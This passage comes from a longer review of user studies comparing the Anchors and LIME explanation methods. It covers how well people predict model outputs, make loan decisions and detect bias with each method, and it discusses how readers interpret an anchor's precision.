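The large gap in the precision column is between a LIME reader who answers every case and an anchor reader who answers only the few that the rule covers. The coverage columns give a fairer comparison because both readers are equally precise there. Anchors cover more records in four of the nine rows, and LIME covers more in the other five. However, a real reader couldn't use LIME this way, because Ribeiro and colleagues needed the test answers to find the cutoffs, which ranged from 67 to 91 percent.

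A single anchor covers few records, so Ribeiro and colleagues also looked for sets of anchors that together cover as many validation records as possible. Ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the test records. Anchors covered more than LIME at the same precision when explanations were chosen for coverage, but neither method was clearly better when they were chosen at random.

All these simulations assume that readers apply every rule perfectly.

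### The study with 26 students

Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For both the adult and recidivism datasets, each student looked through ten predictions without explanations, then saw two explanations, one at a time. Before the first explanation and after each one, the student predicted the model's output for ten random test cases, answering only when very confident. Each student saw LIME explanations for one dataset and Anchors explanations for the other.

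| Explanations seen | Adult: correct when answering | Adult: answered | Adult: seconds per prediction | Recidivism: correct when answering | Recidivism: answered | Recidivism: seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| One LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
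| Two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |

Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough count of right and wrong answers. Per 100 adult cases, students with no explanation got about 44 right and 36 wrong. With one anchor they got 43 right and none wrong, so the anchor removed the errors without adding correct answers. With one LIME explanation they got about 61 right and 28 wrong.

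The comparison changed when students saw a second explanation. On the adult data, students with two anchors got about 54 right and 8 wrong per 100 cases, while those with two LIME explanations got about 71 right and 8 wrong. LIME was ahead on accuracy, but each prediction took more than three times as long. On the recidivism data, LIME was as precise as anchors after one explanation, and students using it answered more than twice as many cases. After two explanations, anchors were clearly better, with about 2 wrong answers per 100 cases compared with 17 for LIME.

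The students also predicted a system's answers to questions about two photographs. With one anchor, their predictions were right 93.0 and 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 and 76.3 percent with LIME. For the first photograph, students did slightly worse with LIME than with no explanation (61.5 percent). Students with anchors made predictions for about 30 percent of the questions, and students with LIME did so for 71.5 and 54.2 percent.

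These results support the main argument for anchors, that readers can see where a rule stops applying. Everyone could say "I don't know", but students with LIME often answered when they shouldn't have.

The anchors may not fully explain the students' results, though. In the simulations, an average anchor for the adult data covered between 8 and 11 percent of the test records, yet students who had seen one anchor answered 43 percent of the cases. Either they saw unusually broad anchors or they also relied on the ten predictions they had seen earlier.

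The sample was also small. The published percentages fit 13 students per condition with ten cases each, so the 100 percent on the adult data is based on 56 answers. The figure fell to 87.4 percent after the second anchor, which is about ten errors in 81 answers. Ribeiro and colleagues don't explain this drop. The students may have applied the rules to cases they didn't cover, or the second anchor may have had more exceptions.

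Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors to LIME and 24 expected to be more precise with anchors. The other two expected to do better with LIME but were more precise with anchors.

### When people have to answer every time

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that letting people skip cases favors very narrow explanations, so they made participants predict every case. They also chose cases so that the model was wrong on half, because otherwise people can score well by guessing the true answer without understanding the model.

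They ran two kinds of test, each with a round of predictions before the explanations and another round on the same cases afterward:

- In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations, and repeated their predictions. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting.
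- In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. In the second round they also had an explanation of the original prediction.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses across five explanation methods, using film reviews and the adult data. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error. The first two rows group the responses by data type, and the last two by test type.

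| Responses | Average accuracy before | Change with Anchors | Change with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 70.7% | +5.0 (±8.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Text | 62.7% | +1.7 (±9.4) | +1.0 (±9.6) |
| Forward test | 69.7% | +0.9 (±10.5) | +5.7 (±9.1) |
| Counterfactual test | 63.1% | +5.7 (±7.9) | +5.3 (±10.6) |

The advantage of Anchors over LIME did not appear in these results. None of the gains with Anchors is statistically significant, while LIME's gain on tables is. This doesn't establish that LIME is better, because the two methods differ by about 6 points on tables, which could easily be chance with margins of error this wide. The results also don't rule out a gain of more than 10 points from Anchors on tables.

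One counterfactual case shows why anchors do less well when people can't skip a case. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence began "A teary film", so the rule no longer applied and didn't indicate which answer to expect. The model rated the altered sentence as negative. Only 7 of the 13 responses from people who had seen an explanation of any kind were correct.

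Which test is more relevant depends on the reader's job. An auditor who can set uncertain cases aside and run the model on them benefits from knowing when a rule doesn't apply, but someone who has to predict every decision gains little from a rule that covers a tenth of them.

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system reached its prediction. Anchors averaged 3.9 for text and 5.0 for tabular data, and LIME averaged 4.8 and 5.4. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the system's output correctly more often after seeing explanations they rated highly. The students' preference for anchors in 2018 is therefore weak evidence that anchors helped them.

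Using software in place of human participants makes such tests cheaper. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), a trained model, or agent, takes a version of the forward test. After 16 training examples it reached 94.2 percent accuracy with LIME, 89.2 percent with Anchors and 82.3 percent with no explanation, the same order as the human results for tabular data. But the agent received the explanation of the case it had to predict, and a LIME explanation of a case largely reveals the model's output. Hase and Bansal kept the explained cases separate from the test cases to avoid this. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns of a related problem, that language models used as simulated readers can bypass the explanations.

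### Do anchors improve people's own decisions?

A loan officer usually wants to make the right decision, not to predict the model. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested whether explanations help with such decisions. They recruited 288 people online, most of whom had little experience with loans. After eight practice cases with feedback, participants accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One group had no help, and another saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation each: an Anchors rule, SHAP values, similar past cases, or changes that would have reversed the prediction.

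Cau and Spano scored the decisions against the true outcomes and chose cases so that the model was wrong on three of every eight. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy at the strict level they had set in advance. SHAP and the reversing changes came closest, while Anchors showed no trend toward improvement.

Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, and twelve complained that they were hard to understand or gave no reasoning. This complaint is reasonable, since an anchor lists conditions that were enough for the prediction without explaining why they matter.

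### How much depends on the display?

Anchors usually appear as text and attributions as colored bars, so comparing the two also means comparing their displays. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues studied six displays with 438 participants, most of them not experts in machine learning. Each participant saw one display for seven loan decisions. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and it favored men.

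The Anchors display showed the rule as text with colored conditions, along with its precision and examples that did and didn't satisfy it. Two of the other displays were SHAP charts, and ELI5 was a colored table of feature contributions. Ceteris-Paribus profiles were graphs of how the output changes when one feature changes.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
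| SHAP waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force chart | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Each number is the average of participants' total scores over the seven decisions, and the display significantly affected all three. Anchors had the lowest comprehension score but the second-highest trust. Since the model was biased, this extra trust isn't a success. Kaufman and colleagues found that people who understood the model better noticed more bias and so trusted it less.

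The comprehension score puts Anchors at a disadvantage. Participants had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed toward "yes" or "no". Attributions show the last two directly, but an anchor doesn't rank its features or give each one a direction. The questions were also about the applicant on the screen, so they didn't test whether people could use a rule to predict new cases. Kaufman and colleagues also standardized the order and contributions of the features across displays, using SHAP's order by default. This makes the displays easier to compare but reveals less about the explanations each method would normally produce.

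Follow-up experiments by Kaufman and colleagues confirmed that the display alone can change what people conclude. Adding explicit values to the Ceteris-Paribus graphs substantially improved comprehension, increased perceived bias and lowered trust. In another experiment, a display designed to make the bias less noticeable raised trust in the same biased model, with almost no effect on comprehension. These experiments didn't include anchors, so we don't know how much a better display would help there. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*, Nabli, Sukpanichnant and colleagues (2024) compared charts and text for a tool that assesses cancer risk. They conclude more cautiously that in some contexts the format may matter most for users' experience.

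In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) came closer to comparing rules with weights as such. Their 340 participants predicted the outputs of two neural networks using linear weights, a decision tree, or both. The trees described the whole model, so they weren't anchors. Weights helped most with wine quality, where the features' effects were roughly linear, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were not. This suggests that neither form is better for every model.

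Rawshan and colleagues also found that people could use rules much better while looking at them than from memory, which wasn't true of weights. This may partly explain why Anchors did poorly in Hase and Bansal's forward test, where participants had to remember the explanations. The average gain with Anchors was higher in the counterfactual test, where the explanation was in view, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

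### What do readers think the precision refers to?

Cau and Spano's study showed the rule with its precision and coverage, next to the model's confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83 percent. A precision of 95 percent means that the model made the same prediction on 95 percent of the test inputs that fit the rule, many of which combine facts from different people. A reader could easily take it to mean that the decision has a 95 percent chance of being right.

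None of these researchers report asking participants which inputs the precision refers to. Hase and Bansal recruited students with some quantitative training because they expected the conditional probabilities in the explanations to be difficult for other people. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found that readers draw overconfident conclusions about things that explanations don't specify. They didn't test Anchors, but an anchor leaves out a detail of this kind, because it doesn't specify where the test inputs come from.

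The loan model from the earlier sections could provide a direct test. In one version of the lender's records, {high income} has a precision of 0.85 on altered records, but the model approves only 75 percent of real high earners. Researchers could show people the rule and its precision, then ask how many of the next 100 high earners the model will approve. Anyone who answers 85 has mistaken precision on altered records for the approval rate among real high earners.
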